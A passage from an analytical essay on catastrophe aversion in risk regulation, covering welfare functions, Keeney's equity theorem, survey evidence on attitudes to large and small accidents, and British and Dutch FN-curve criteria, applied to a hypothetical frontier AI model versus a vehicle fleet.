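A planner's attitude to catastrophe matters only when she applies a function to the whole group's result. With a transformed welfare function, she averages utility across the people in each outcome, transforms that average, and takes the expected value. If she uses the square root, Shared fate scores ½ × √1 + ½ × √0 = 0.5, and the others score √½, about 0.71. If she squares the average instead, Shared fate still scores 0.5, but the others score 0.25.

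| Welfare function | Shared fate | Opposite fates | Fixed victim | Attitude to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 | neutral |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | neutral |
| Ex post prioritarian | 1 | 1 | 1 | neutral |
| Transformed, square root | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | averse |
| Transformed, square | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | accepting |

Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral too. It multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life, which reflects how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. Rheinberger and Treich give the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure as about $8 million, which values the expected deaths from Fleet A and Model B at $2.4 billion a year each. They also point out that the leading economic models of climate change are neutral, because these models rest on a utilitarian welfare function.

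A planner can therefore adopt a coherent catastrophe-averse formula and may still see little difference between Fleet A and Model B. Suppose she measures welfare as the square root of the share of the 60 million inhabitants who are alive at the end of the year. Model B's event leaves 95% of them alive, and √0.95 is about 0.975, so Model B's expected loss of welfare is only about 1.3% larger than Fleet A's. To get a ratio of 6 or 20, she needs a function like d^1.2, which curves sharply near zero deaths, and she would have to defend that curve, not just aversion in general.

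In a simple model from Rheinberger and Treich, a planner pays to reduce the damage to each victim. A catastrophe-averse planner pays more than a neutral one for the same risk, but she doesn't always pay more when the risk becomes more catastrophic. Whether she does depends on the third derivative of her transformation, roughly how quickly its curvature changes. Aversion alone therefore doesn't establish that a regulator should demand more spending per expected death on Model B than on Fleet A.

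### The conflict with sharing risk equally

Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that catastrophe aversion conflicts with the wish to share risks equally. Suppose two people have independent risks of death of 1/2 and 1/4. The chance that both die is 1/8. If a planner equalizes the risks at 3/8 each, that chance rises to 9/64, because two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. Expected deaths are still 3/4, so the chance that neither dies also rises. Equalizing the risks therefore makes the number of deaths more variable, and a catastrophe-averse planner would prefer the unequal risks.

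Catastrophe aversion can look monstrous in a large population. A planner who cared only about expected deaths and bunching would rather kill 300 named people for certain than expose each of 60 million people to an independent 1 in 200,000 risk of death, because the yearly total would then never vary. But even with γ = 2 applied to yearly totals, she would consider the shared risk only about 0.3% worse, so a small concern for fairness would reverse her choice.

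Keeney's proof assumes independent risks. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) drops that assumption. In its version of the two-person example, evening out the risks can also change how they are correlated. The fairer arrangement is less catastrophic than the original if the two people never die together, but if they always die together, the chance of a double death triples to 3/8. The two arrangements are equally catastrophic when the correlation in the fairer one is about −0.07. For two people, evening out the risks makes the distribution more catastrophic unless it also lowers the correlation far enough.

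Larger groups are harder to analyse, because pairwise correlations don't fully describe how people's risks depend on one another. Bernard and colleagues give an example with three people in which every pair of risks is uncorrelated before and after a planner evens out two of them. The variance of total deaths rises, but the new distribution is not a mean-preserving spread of the old one.

They also give the example of a better car navigation system, which could reduce the difference in risk between good and bad drivers but might fail in every car on the same day because of a software bug. The system would make drivers' risks both more equal and more dependent on one another. Automated vehicles could have the same effect on a larger scale, because they share software and differences in driving skill would no longer matter.

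The theorem is a weak objection to a stricter limit on Model B. Each inhabitant faces the same risk under Model B as under Fleet A, so a planner who prefers Fleet A isn't shifting risk onto anyone. Nearly all of Model B's extra variance comes from correlation, which the planner could reduce without distributing risk less equally.

A different kind of equality does favour bunching. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguish equality of risk beforehand from equality of outcomes. A planner who cares about equal outcomes may prefer Shared fate, in which Ann and Bob always end up equal, to Opposite fates, just as Schelling's family might prefer one aircraft. But Model B's event kills one person in twenty and leaves 57 million survivors, many of them bereaved, so it isn't a shared fate. If the planner squares the share of people left alive,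 as in the accepting row of the table, Model B's expected loss is only about 2.5% smaller than Fleet A's.

### The case for aversion, and what a neutral planner already counts

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued for catastrophe aversion using three imaginary environmental problems, which Rheinberger and Treich reproduce from his 2007 work. The first has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, and otherwise kills nobody. The second has an even chance of killing 400 people or nobody. The third is certain to kill 200. Expected deaths are 200 in each case, but Sunstein would give priority to the first. He argues that the social cost of losing 200 million people is much more than a million times that of losing 200. Under the harm function d^γ with an exponent of 1.2, counting each problem as a single event, the expected harm of the first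 problem is about 16 times that of the third.

Many people will share his judgment, but the example doesn't isolate bunching. A country that lost two-thirds of its people would also lose most of its doctors, farmers, engineers and officials. Survivors might starve or die of treatable illnesses, and any remaining government might be unable to keep order. If so, the true death toll is above 200 million, and the expected deaths are not equal.

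Smaller disasters have similar effects. A city's hospitals can treat 300 badly injured people over a year, but if all 300 arrive in one afternoon, some will die who could have been saved. The victims may include rescue crews and the people who know how to restore power. A society that loses a few people at a time can train replacements and learn from each accident, which is harder when the losses come all at once.

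These are good reasons to fear catastrophes, and a neutral planner already counts them. Suppose Model B's event killed 3 million people directly and another million through overcrowded hospitals and broken supply lines. Its expected deaths would be 400 a year, not 300, and even with no aversion to catastrophe she would treat it as a third worse than Fleet A. She could count lost institutions and lost knowledge in the same way. If she also raised γ above 1 for those effects, she would count them twice. Aversion to bunching itself is any preference that remains when the totals are equal and include every indirect loss.

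The economist Marc Fleurbaey doubts that anything remains. In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), he suggests that catastrophe avoidance appeals to people only when they worry that a disaster for one generation will put later generations at risk. His framework already includes everyone affected, future people among them, so he sees no need for an extra penalty. (Human extinction is the extreme case of such a loss.)

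Indirect losses would have to be enormous to justify the larger ratios in the table. For Model B's event to be about 20 times as bad as its direct deaths, the indirect losses would have to be as bad as about 56 million more deaths, nearly the whole remaining population. Even the ratio of 6 requires losses equivalent to about 16 million more deaths. That is conceivable if the event destroyed the state or endangered future generations, but much less plausible if the country recovered in a decade.

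Some indirect losses also grow more slowly than the number of deaths. Zeckhauser (1996), in *The Economics of Catastrophes*, counts as losses the fear before an event and the distress after it among people who were never in danger. These depend heavily on publicity. He argues that a small, widely publicised disaster does far more harm to onlookers, relative to its direct harm, than a large one with the same publicity. His example is that the murder of one priest in Haiti in 1994 influenced US foreign policy more than the massacre of hundreds of thousands of people in Rwanda. If public distress were the only indirect loss, the right exponent might be below 1.

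Zeckhauser thinks people give too much weight to concentrated losses, a habit he calls the "catastrophe mentality". People saw a 1994 airliner crash near Pittsburgh that killed about 130 as a catastrophe, but not the thousand or so road deaths that week. The habit can itself cause deaths. He writes that the radiation leak at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was too small to cause even one expected case of cancer, yet it helped stop the growth of American nuclear power for decades, while coal power remained far more hazardous to health. A planner who adopts the public's aversion without examining it could make the same mistake.

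Some arguments for extra precaution don't involve catastrophe aversion. Sunstein (2006) gives three grounds for it in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Second, politicians may delay when the costs of precaution are immediate and the benefits are far off. Third, risk, where the probabilities are known, differs from uncertainty, where they aren't. Correcting the first two problems would only bring society up to neutrality. Uncertainty might justify going further with a real frontier model, but the reason would be the unknown probabilities rather than the bunching of losses.

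### Objections to aversion

The simplest objection to catastrophe aversion is that every death matters equally. At γ = 1.2, with deaths counted by accident, a planner would let 19 people die in separate crashes to avoid one expected death from Model B. The planner might answer that she values each victim the same, but that a society which loses 3 million people at once suffers a further loss beyond those lives. A neutral planner would also count that loss, as an indirect one, if it falls on survivors or future people. If it falls on nobody, it is hard to see why it should outweigh 19 lives.

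A defender of catastrophe aversion can reply that people often care about patterns as well as totals. Egalitarians, for example, think it is bad for some people to be much worse off than others, even when nobody would gain from levelling down. Perhaps the way deaths are spread across possible futures can matter too. This reply shows that aversion isn't absurd, but the analogy is awkward because equality of outcomes favours Shared fate. Indirect losses give the second premise firmer support, and how much stricter the limits should be then depends on what a particular disaster would destroy.

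Another objection comes from the Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. Suppose Model B's event became ten times less likely. Each inhabitant's risk from Model B would then be a tenth of her risk from Fleet A, so she would prefer Model B if she cared only about her own survival. A planner who raises the number of deaths in each accident to the power of 1.2 would still choose Fleet A, overruling all 60 million people because of how the deaths are grouped, which none of them care about.

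John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem generalises the point. *Aggregate Risk and the Pareto Principle* (Al-Najjar and Pomatto, 2018) explains that a planner who maximises expected social welfare and applies the Pareto principle to risky choices must rank policies by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The planner must therefore be indifferent between two policies that give everyone the same individual risks, even if those risks are more correlated under one policy than the other.

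Al-Najjar and Pomatto respond by restricting the principle to policies under which people's risks are independent. They add a condition that groups of equal size count equally, and derive a transformed welfare function like the one in the table, which is catastrophe averse if the transformation is concave. Fleurbaey instead restricts the principle to cases where everyone is sure to end up equally well off, because the population is then like one person taking a risk. This rules out catastrophe aversion when everyone shares the same fate. Model B falls outside both restrictions, since its victims' deaths are correlated and its survivors end up far better off than its victims, so neither version of the principle settles how to treat it without further moral assumptions.

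The objection is also weaker if people care about more than their own survival. Al-Najjar and Pomatto assume, as economists usually do, that each person's utility depends only on her own outcome, and they acknowledge that this may be inappropriate in some settings. If the inhabitants would accept a somewhat higher personal risk to protect their families or their country, a planner who agrees with them isn't overruling anyone. But the inhabitants would then be counting indirect losses, as a neutral planner does.

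A more technical problem is non-separability: the value of a policy can depend on people whom it doesn't affect. Suppose a planner applies d^1.2 to yearly death totals and is considering a road barrier that would save ten lives. In a year when an outbreak has killed 3 million people elsewhere, the barrier counts about six times as much as in an ordinary year, although the ten people it saves get the same benefit in either year. Fleurbaey notes that the problem extends across generations, since people now would have to consider the wellbeing of the dead before deciding what to do for the living.

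According to Rheinberger and Treich, a welfare function can be sensitive to catastrophe only if it is non-separable, so catastrophe acceptance has the same problem as catastrophe aversion. Fleurbaey's preferred functions have this problem too, and he treats it as a practical drawback. Counting each accident separately would keep the outbreak from affecting the value of the barrier, but we would again have to decide what counts as one accident.

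Some forms of aversion are too strict to use. Peterson (2002), in *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion*, lists several desirable properties of a catastrophe-averse decision rule and finds that they are inconsistent with each other. He concludes that planners should give up "rigid" aversion, such as the maximin rule, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes, and he considers a less rigid alternative. Under maximin, a planner who compared only deaths would reject Model B in favour of Fleet A even if Model B's event had a one in a trillion chance. The harm function d^γ doesn't have this problem, because a low enough probability always offsets the extra weight. At γ = 1.2, with harm counted per accident, Model B is no worse than Fleet A once the yearly chance of its event falls to about 1 in 200,000.

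## What people choose when asked about large and small accidents

The argument for stricter frontier AI limits appeals to what a consistent society would do, so it matters whether people mind deaths in one large accident more than the same number spread across many small ones. Regulators have long assumed they do. According to Rheinberger and Treich, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1975 that the public seems more willing to accept a large toll from many small accidents than a smaller toll from rare, severe ones.

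Researchers have since asked people directly, and most of the results contradict the Commission. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies published between 1981 and 2012. They class 13 as catastrophe acceptance (a preference for bunched deaths), three as aversion and three as mixed. The count is only rough because three of the papers appear twice and some samples were tiny. Every choice was also hypothetical. Few participants had ever had to decide for a whole population, and researchers typically told them to ignore the cost of safety.

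### Preventing one large accident or many small ones

In 1984 Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though, according to the reviewers, reducing the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

Ranking studies ask people to compare outcomes or put them in order. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) reports a survey of attitudes to safety on the London Underground. Of 222 respondents, 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Only 23% would have spent a fixed safety budget on preventing large accidents.

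The same research found that safety on the Underground should have a substantially higher value than safety on the roads. Jones-Lee and Loomes attributed the whole premium to control, voluntariness and responsibility, not to the possibility of a catastrophic accident. A driver can slow down, but an Underground passenger has to rely on the operator. Responsibility also mattered in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010), where respondents put a higher value on preventing deaths caused by failures of the rail system than on preventing deaths caused by an adult victim's own irresponsible behaviour.

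Officials may weigh large and small accidents differently from the public. When Carlsson and colleagues (2012) asked about traffic safety in Sweden, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent single-death accidents. Among public administrators, about 40% favoured preventing large accidents, about 40% favoured preventing small ones, and the rest were indifferent.

### Gambles with lives

In a standard gamble, people choose between a guaranteed number of deaths and a gamble with the same expected number. Choosing the gamble counts as accepting the risk of a larger loss, since more people may die than under the guaranteed option. Baruch Fischhoff used this design in 1983 with losses of 100 to 100,000 lives, and at least 70% of his participants chose the gamble in every version.

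Hammerton and colleagues had found the opposite in 1982. They asked 118 people whether society should sacrifice one anonymous member of a group of 100 or expose each member to an independent 1 in 100 risk of death. Both options have one expected death, but the independent risks have about a 37% chance of killing nobody and a 26% chance of killing two or more. Of the 118 people, 100 approved of the sacrifice. When Keller and Sarin later tried to reproduce this result with 53 people, 42 preferred the independent risks. With two samples this small, it is hard to tell whether the wording, the participants or something else caused the reversal.

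When one option makes a death certain, people may dislike it for reasons unrelated to whether deaths happen together. A paired gamble avoids this by making both options risky. In one of Keller and Sarin's versions, participants had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders, each of whom had a 15% chance of dying without it. Equal doses would reduce everyone's risk to 10%. Double doses for the 50 northerners would reduce their risk to 5% and leave the 50 southerners at 15%. Both options have ten expected deaths, and 52 of the 53 participants chose equal doses.

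Equal doses are formally the more catastrophic option, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths against 2.96 for unequal doses, but nobody could have sensed that difference. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and the answers matched people's choices almost perfectly. The experiment is good evidence that people want to share risks equally, but very weak evidence that they prefer deaths to be bunched. Keeney proved that wanting to share risks equally conflicts with catastrophe aversion.

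The wording of a choice can change which option most people prefer, an effect psychologists call framing. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 Americans. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. The second had a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that all 600 would. Of those given this description, 78% chose the gamble. When the researchers instead described the same programmes by the number of people saved, with 200 certain to live under the first, 72% chose the certain option.

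Dozens of replications have confirmed the effect. James Druckman (2001) found that 68% chose the certain option when he mentioned only survivors, 23% when he mentioned only deaths, and 43% when he mentioned both. Fischhoff presumed that it is natural to describe such decisions in terms of deaths, which seems reasonable for accidents, but a safety rule can equally well be described as saving lives. When Druckman mentioned both, only 57% chose the more catastrophic option.

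### Estimates of the aversion exponent

Abrahamsson and Johansson (2006) and Rheinberger (2010) used a chain of paired gambles to estimate γ, the exponent in the harm function d^γ, where d is the number of deaths. A participant states the number of deaths that would make two gambles equally bad, and the researcher uses that number to build the next pair. The answers form a scale on which each step adds the same amount of harm. For example, somebody who thinks that going from 10 deaths to 25 is as bad as going from none to 10 has an exponent of about 0.76. In both studies, most participants had exponents below 1, which means they were catastrophe accepting.

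In a discrete choice experiment, people choose among safety policies that differ in how often accidents happen and how many people each accident kills. Researchers use a statistical model to infer how much weight participants gave to each feature. In Rheinberger's experiment on road accidents, the estimate of γ was 0.84. At that value, an accident that kills six people counts about as much as 4.5 accidents that kill one person each.

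Applying the same exponent to each accident separately would make Model B only about one-eleventh as harmful as Fleet A. A regulator who wanted equal harm from both would then allow Model B about 3,300 expected deaths a year and Fleet A 300. This result is a good reason not to extrapolate from Rheinberger's scenarios, which involved between one and six deaths a year. Model B's event kills at least half a million times as many people.

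Itaoka and colleagues (2006) got a different result for nuclear power. Their discrete choice experiment on the risks of fossil fuel and nuclear power, with 4,000 to 20,000 deaths at stake, found catastrophe aversion. Participants focused on how many people a nuclear accident would kill and paid little attention to its probability. The death toll was far higher than in Rheinberger's study, but people also dread nuclear accidents more than road accidents, and they have hardly any control over a reactor, whereas they have some control over their risk on the road. Comparing the two studies therefore doesn't show whether the size of the accident or the type of hazard explains the different results.

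Hubert and colleagues (1991) also found strong aversion when they asked 22 senior French administrators what probability of an accident with 100 deaths, or with 1,000, would be as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of an accident with 10 deaths. A neutral official would answer 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and an averse one would give smaller probabilities. Rheinberger and Treich advise caution because these administrators were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind. For instance, an official might expect to lose her job over one disaster but not over the same number of deaths spread across a decade.

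### Numbing, blame and shared losses

One explanation for catastrophe acceptance is psychophysical numbing, in which people feel each further death less as the total rises, much as a hundredth candle brightens a dark room less noticeably than a second. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) found that people were largely insensitive to the number of lives an intervention would save when many more lives were at risk. Later research suggests that knowing how many people will die anyway makes helping feel less worthwhile.

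Numbing is one possible explanation for why an accident that kills 1,000 people might seem less than ten times as bad as one that kills 100 (about seven times as bad if γ = 0.84). Rheinberger's participants said afterwards that a planner should answer for many small accidents, but they regarded rare large ones as random acts. Olivola and Sagara (2009) changed people's choices in the disease problem by first showing them different distributions of death tolls, which suggests that their choices depend partly on what they have recently seen or heard about.

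People also tend to exaggerate small probabilities, which should make rare disasters seem worse. In *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, Manghi and Di Cagno (2025) found that participants treated a 5% chance of losing money as though it were 16%, on average. If people exaggerate the chance of deadly accidents in the same way, whatever causes catastrophe acceptance must outweigh the exaggeration.

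Their experiment, at LUISS university in Rome, mainly tested whether a risk seems less serious when other people share it. Each of 91 participants, most of them students, had €20 and a 5% chance of losing it. In one condition, a separate random draw for each person decided whether they lost the money. In the other, a single draw decided whether everybody lost or nobody did. Participants offered an average of €2.21 to remove the individual risk and €1.92 to remove the shared one, although each person's expected loss was €1 in both. In a separate hypothetical question, they said they would pay more to eliminate the risk of a fatal illness than the risk of nuclear war.

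The result fits the idea that losing alongside others is easier to bear. Friedl and colleagues (2014) also found that people would pay more to insure against independent losses than against correlated ones. But Manghi and Di Cagno don't make clear whether one person's payment would have removed the shared risk for everybody. If it would have, some participants may have offered less because they hoped somebody else would pay. Their paper also reports 99 degrees of freedom for a paired test that should have 90, so the statistics need checking. In any case, the stakes were small sums of money and the losers all lost equally, whereas the harm from Model B's event would not be shared equally.

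### Human extinction

Only four of the 19 results in the review involve more than 1,000 deaths. One, attributed to Sunstein (2007), involves up to 200 million deaths. The review counts it as acceptance, but its description of the experiments doesn't include the sample or the wording. There is therefore very little evidence about attitudes to an event as large as Model B's.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Choosing the second meant they considered extinction uniquely bad.

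The researchers also tried several variations. In one the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, they reminded participants that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and have a long future, and in a fourth, they told participants that survivors' descendants would have an extremely good future. They ran the study with the British public, repeated it with the American public, and gave two of the versions to Oxford students.

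| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Extremely good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The percentages are the shares of people who considered extinction uniquely bad. All the variations raised the share in both countries, although the American result for sterilisation narrowly missed statistical significance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences unless something draws attention to them. Of 28 people whose main cause was reducing extinction risks, 24 considered extinction uniquely bad without any prompt.

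The majority answer to the basic question is compatible with catastrophe acceptance, neutrality or considerable aversion. The first difference is four times as many deaths as the second, so anyone who simply counted deaths would call it greater, and so would a moderately averse person. Under the harm function d^γ, the second difference is greater only when γ is above about 3.1. People did consider extinction important. In a separate American sample of 183, 78% called it bad, and on average participants considered reducing its risk more important to fund than other areas of government such as education and health care.

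### Tolerated risk from AI

Surveys about AI usually measure how much people worry, not how much risk they would accept. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 25% of 3,543 Australians saw a risk of human extinction from AI within twenty years, up from 20% in 2023. Someone who sees that risk could still want development to continue.

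Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, summarises a survey that did ask about tolerance. Of 933 Australians, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which Noetel puts at a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight. This standard is demanding, but it can't distinguish Fleet A from Model B because it concerns individual risk, and both give an inhabitant the same yearly risk as taking 150 such flights.

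The survey also found that 80% of respondents would support a ten-year delay to advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A catastrophe-neutral person might agree, because if the catastrophe killed 3 million people, the delay would prevent 135,000 expected deaths, which could well be worth going ten years without the benefits of advanced AI.

Half the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by twenty years, an answer that is harder to explain by counting expected deaths. Even if the catastrophe killed everyone at once, a 1% chance of it would mean that someone with forty years left to live would lose 0.4 expected years, far less than the twenty she would gain. Refusing could reflect catastrophe aversion, but it could also reflect concern for future generations or doubt that the promised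 benefits would arrive. Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

Noetel is one of the researchers and uses the results to argue for stronger regulation, so independent surveys in other countries would be valuable. Opinions may also have changed since the technical report, which dates from November 2025 according to University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off a wave of public alarm about extinction in September 2026. Public fear can rise quickly after a salient event. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, people living near a nuclear plant in China thought a nuclear accident was much more likely and the risk much less acceptable than they had before.

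### Whether these preferences should bind a regulator

A regulator acts on the public's behalf, so she has some reason to follow its preferences even when she disagrees with them. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that most participants in the studies don't want catastrophe-averse rules for risks of death and injury. If she imposed such rules anyway, she could not honestly claim to be following the public's wishes.

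But she can't follow a preference that reverses when somebody replaces "400 will die" with "200 will be saved". Numbing gives her another reason to doubt people's answers, because it seems to be a failure to register large numbers. If people saw that their answers implied that the thousandth victim matters less than the first, few would defend that view.

However, discounting numbed answers doesn't produce catastrophe aversion. If people are catastrophe accepting only because they stop feeling additional deaths, correcting that mistake would raise γ only to 1, and raising it further would need a separate reason. The regulator should be as suspicious of dread as of numbing. Participants in the nuclear study who ignored the probability of an accident also made a mistake, which pushed them towards aversion.

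The reminder in the extinction study did more than change the wording, because it added a consequence that people may have overlooked. A regulator could reasonably give more weight to people's answers after they have considered the long term. Even after the reminder, only half the British participants and two-fifths of the Americans considered extinction uniquely bad, so she would still be choosing between two large groups of citizens. These answers also concern the loss of humanity's whole future, which Model B's event would not cause.

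Regulators can also overestimate how strongly the public distinguishes between hazards. Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2002) found that features such as dread and control affected which safety programmes people wanted to prioritise. But when people traded deaths from one hazard against deaths from another, they weighted them much more equally than existing public policy did.

The preference for protecting people who have little control over a danger is easier to defend than numbing or dread. It would support a stricter limit on Model B, because most of the victims might never have used the model or agreed to its release. But it would also apply to automated vehicles, since a passenger in a driverless car depends on the operator as much as an Underground passenger does, and a pedestrian has no say in whose software drives the cars coming towards her.

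## Limits that tighten with the number of deaths

Some regulators of chemical plants and pipelines use a line on a graph to limit how often large accidents may happen. The more people an accident would kill, the less often it is allowed. Whether the line reflects catastrophe aversion depends on how steeply it falls.

### Reading an FN curve

An FN curve shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, for every value of N. Suppose a chemical site could have three kinds of accident:

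| Deaths in the accident | How often it happens | F, frequency of at least that many deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | once in 1,000 years | 1.11 × 10⁻³ a year |
| 40 | once in 10,000 years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ a year |
| 200 | once in 100,000 years | 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year |

The last column is a running total from the bottom row up, because an accident that kills 200 people also counts as one that kills at least 40 and at least 5. The curve therefore never rises as N grows. Both axes are usually logarithmic, with each equal step multiplying the value by ten, so one graph can cover both single deaths and thousands.

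The curve also gives the expected deaths. Adding the values of F at N = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives 0.011 deaths a year for this site. (The 40-death accident contributes to F at every N from 1 to 40, so the sum counts it 40 times.)

An FN criterion line is a regulator's upper limit on the same graph. *Safety Standards*, an online textbook chapter from TU Delft, gives its usual form as

F(N) ≤ C/N^α,

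where C is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person and α sets how fast the limit falls. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line with a slope of −α. A site passes if its curve is on or below the line at every N. Some regulators add a vertical cut-off, which forbids accidents above a certain size however rare they are. That would rule out Model B at any probability, much as the maximin rule does.

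### Why a falling line need not express aversion

When α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The table is based on a C of 0.01 and the assumption that each site can have only one kind of accident.

| Deaths in the accident | Permitted frequency, α = 1 | Expected deaths a year | Permitted frequency, α = 2 | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 years | 0.01 | 1 in 100 years | 0.01 |
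| 10 | 1 in 1,000 years | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 years | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 years | 0.01 | 1 in 100 million years | 0.00001 |
| 3 million | 1 in 300 million years | 0.01 | 1 in 900 trillion years | about 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

With α = 1, expected deaths are the same in every row, so a neutral regulator could choose this line. Someone who rejects the argument's second premise can therefore still demand that a civilization-scale disaster be far rarer than a fatal car crash.

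Aversion begins when α is above 1, because the permitted expected deaths then fall as accidents get larger. A site with one kind of accident passes the test if F × N^α is no more than C. This limits expected harm under the function d^γ, with γ equal to α and deaths counted per accident. FN lines typically have slopes between −1 and −2, according to *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008). A line matching Rheinberger's estimate of 0.84 from road accidents would be flatter than any of these.

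### The British criterion

Britain's criterion is a single point rather than a line. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

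The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived around a group of industrial installations. Nussey (1992) says that HSE gave evidence on individual and societal risk to two public inquiries there in the 1970s and early 1980s. Parliament discussed the reports, and after improvements to the installations, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The criterion therefore began as a decision about one place. Like the human-driver standard for automated vehicles, it takes an existing risk as its reference, but here ministers had considered the risk and demanded improvements first.

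HSE describes its criteria as guidelines to apply with common sense. It warns that they may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) points out that the criteria are not laid down in law, though industry has accepted them for years.

Turning the 2001 point into a line requires choosing a slope. HSE chose −1 in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major hazard sites and since withdrawn. (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable", and COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations.) HSE told inspectors to judge sites mainly by expected deaths, because recent research had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight. It also noted that the 2001 point was the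 only societal criterion Britain had adopted, and that its policy was not to enforce risk reductions justified only by societal risk. So the best-known British limit on large accidents is neutral in the form HSE gave it, and HSE did not treat it as binding.

The government considered going further. HSE estimated between 2001 and 2004 that about 55 sites would need revised policies, according to *Societal Risk Seminar* (2009), from the British pipeline operators' association UKOPA. In a 2007 HSE public consultation, a large majority of respondents wanted societal risk to count in safety measures and planning decisions. Ministers agreed to work on it and set up advisory groups. But Stanley and colleagues reported in 2018 that there was still no decision on how to put it into practice. The chemical industry had objected that overly strict criteria could put British firms at a disadvantage abroad.

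### The Dutch guide value

The Dutch line is much steeper. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues, in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, give it as

F(N) = 10⁻³/N² a year for each installation.

The Dutch limit began as a rule for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas, and officials later applied it to every site covered by the European directive on major accidents. At 50 deaths, the limit is a frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, 500 times lower than the British point. The chemical site in the first table would satisfy the British criterion with a slope of −1, but its frequency would be about 180 times the Dutch limit at 40 deaths and 400 times the limit at 200.

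Jonkman and colleagues explain that the Dutch had a legal limit for individual risk, but the societal line was a reference value that authorities could exceed if they gave proper reasons. Authorities also had to justify increases in risk that stayed below the line.

National law has since moved away from the line. The Environment and Planning Act replaces the test of societal risk with "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic cloud, according to *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* from NIPV, the Dutch institute for public safety. These are areas where people indoors may not have enough protection in an accident without extra measures. In a memo to the Dutch Senate, Eerste Kamer's *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023), the government explained that the aim is to let local authorities make their own trade-offs openly. The decree containing the new rules,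 Overheid.nl's *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2024), took effect on 1 January 2024.

Some authorities still use the line. The province of South Holland still checks whether a new development would push societal risk above the reference value (Provincie Zuid-Holland, *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18*, 2024). A municipal notice in the Gemeenteblad (2026) still includes societal risk alongside the attention areas, and defines it as the yearly chance that at least ten people near a hazard die.

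Public aversion to large numbers of deaths is the usual reason for squaring N, but it is a weak one, since most of the surveys described earlier found catastrophe acceptance. The Dutch government also hasn't applied this aversion consistently. Jongejan found that cost-benefit studies for flood defences valued each death equally, however many people a flood would kill, even though a flood can kill far more people than an accident at a filling station.

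Another way to arrive at the square is to limit the variability of the national death toll. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed that, for an activity across the whole country,

expected deaths a year + k × standard deviation ≤ 100β.

The committee suggested a value of 3 for k, which expresses aversion. The factor β is larger for dangers that people choose and benefit from: TU Delft lists 1 for driving a car and 0.01 for living near a factory. Suppose the country has n independent sites, each with a small probability p of an accident that kills N people. The standard deviation of the national toll is then about N√(np). If the expected deaths are small enough to ignore, the rule becomes

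p ≤ (100β/(k√n))² / N².

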